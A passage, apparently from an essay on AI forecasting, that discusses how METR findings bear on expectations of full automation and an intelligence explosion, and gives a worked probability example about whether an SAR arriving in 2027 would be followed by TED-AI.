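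Most of these deadlines test when automation will arrive, not what it will lead to. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says METR's findings moved him strongly towards expecting full automation soon, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards. He argues that a doubled pace of progress rules out the view that compute shortages would stop AI labour from helping at all, but that chips could still become a bottleneck later. He also answers sceptics who credit the speed-up to something other than AI. If progress rose without much extra research effort, he argues, then effort must produce more progress than they thought, which strengthens a different part of the feedback loop.

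If no SAR appears by 2028, the forecasts of early automation will have failed, but the claim about what follows automation will remain almost untested. An SAR that arrives on time would test that claim better. Suppose one of the forecasters gives an SAR a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance. Since TED-AI could also do an SAR's work, this implies a 71% chance that if an SAR arrives during 2027, TED-AI follows by the end of the year. If an SAR then arrived in the spring of 2027 and there was still no TED-AI by the spring of 2028, that would count seriously against the theory itself.
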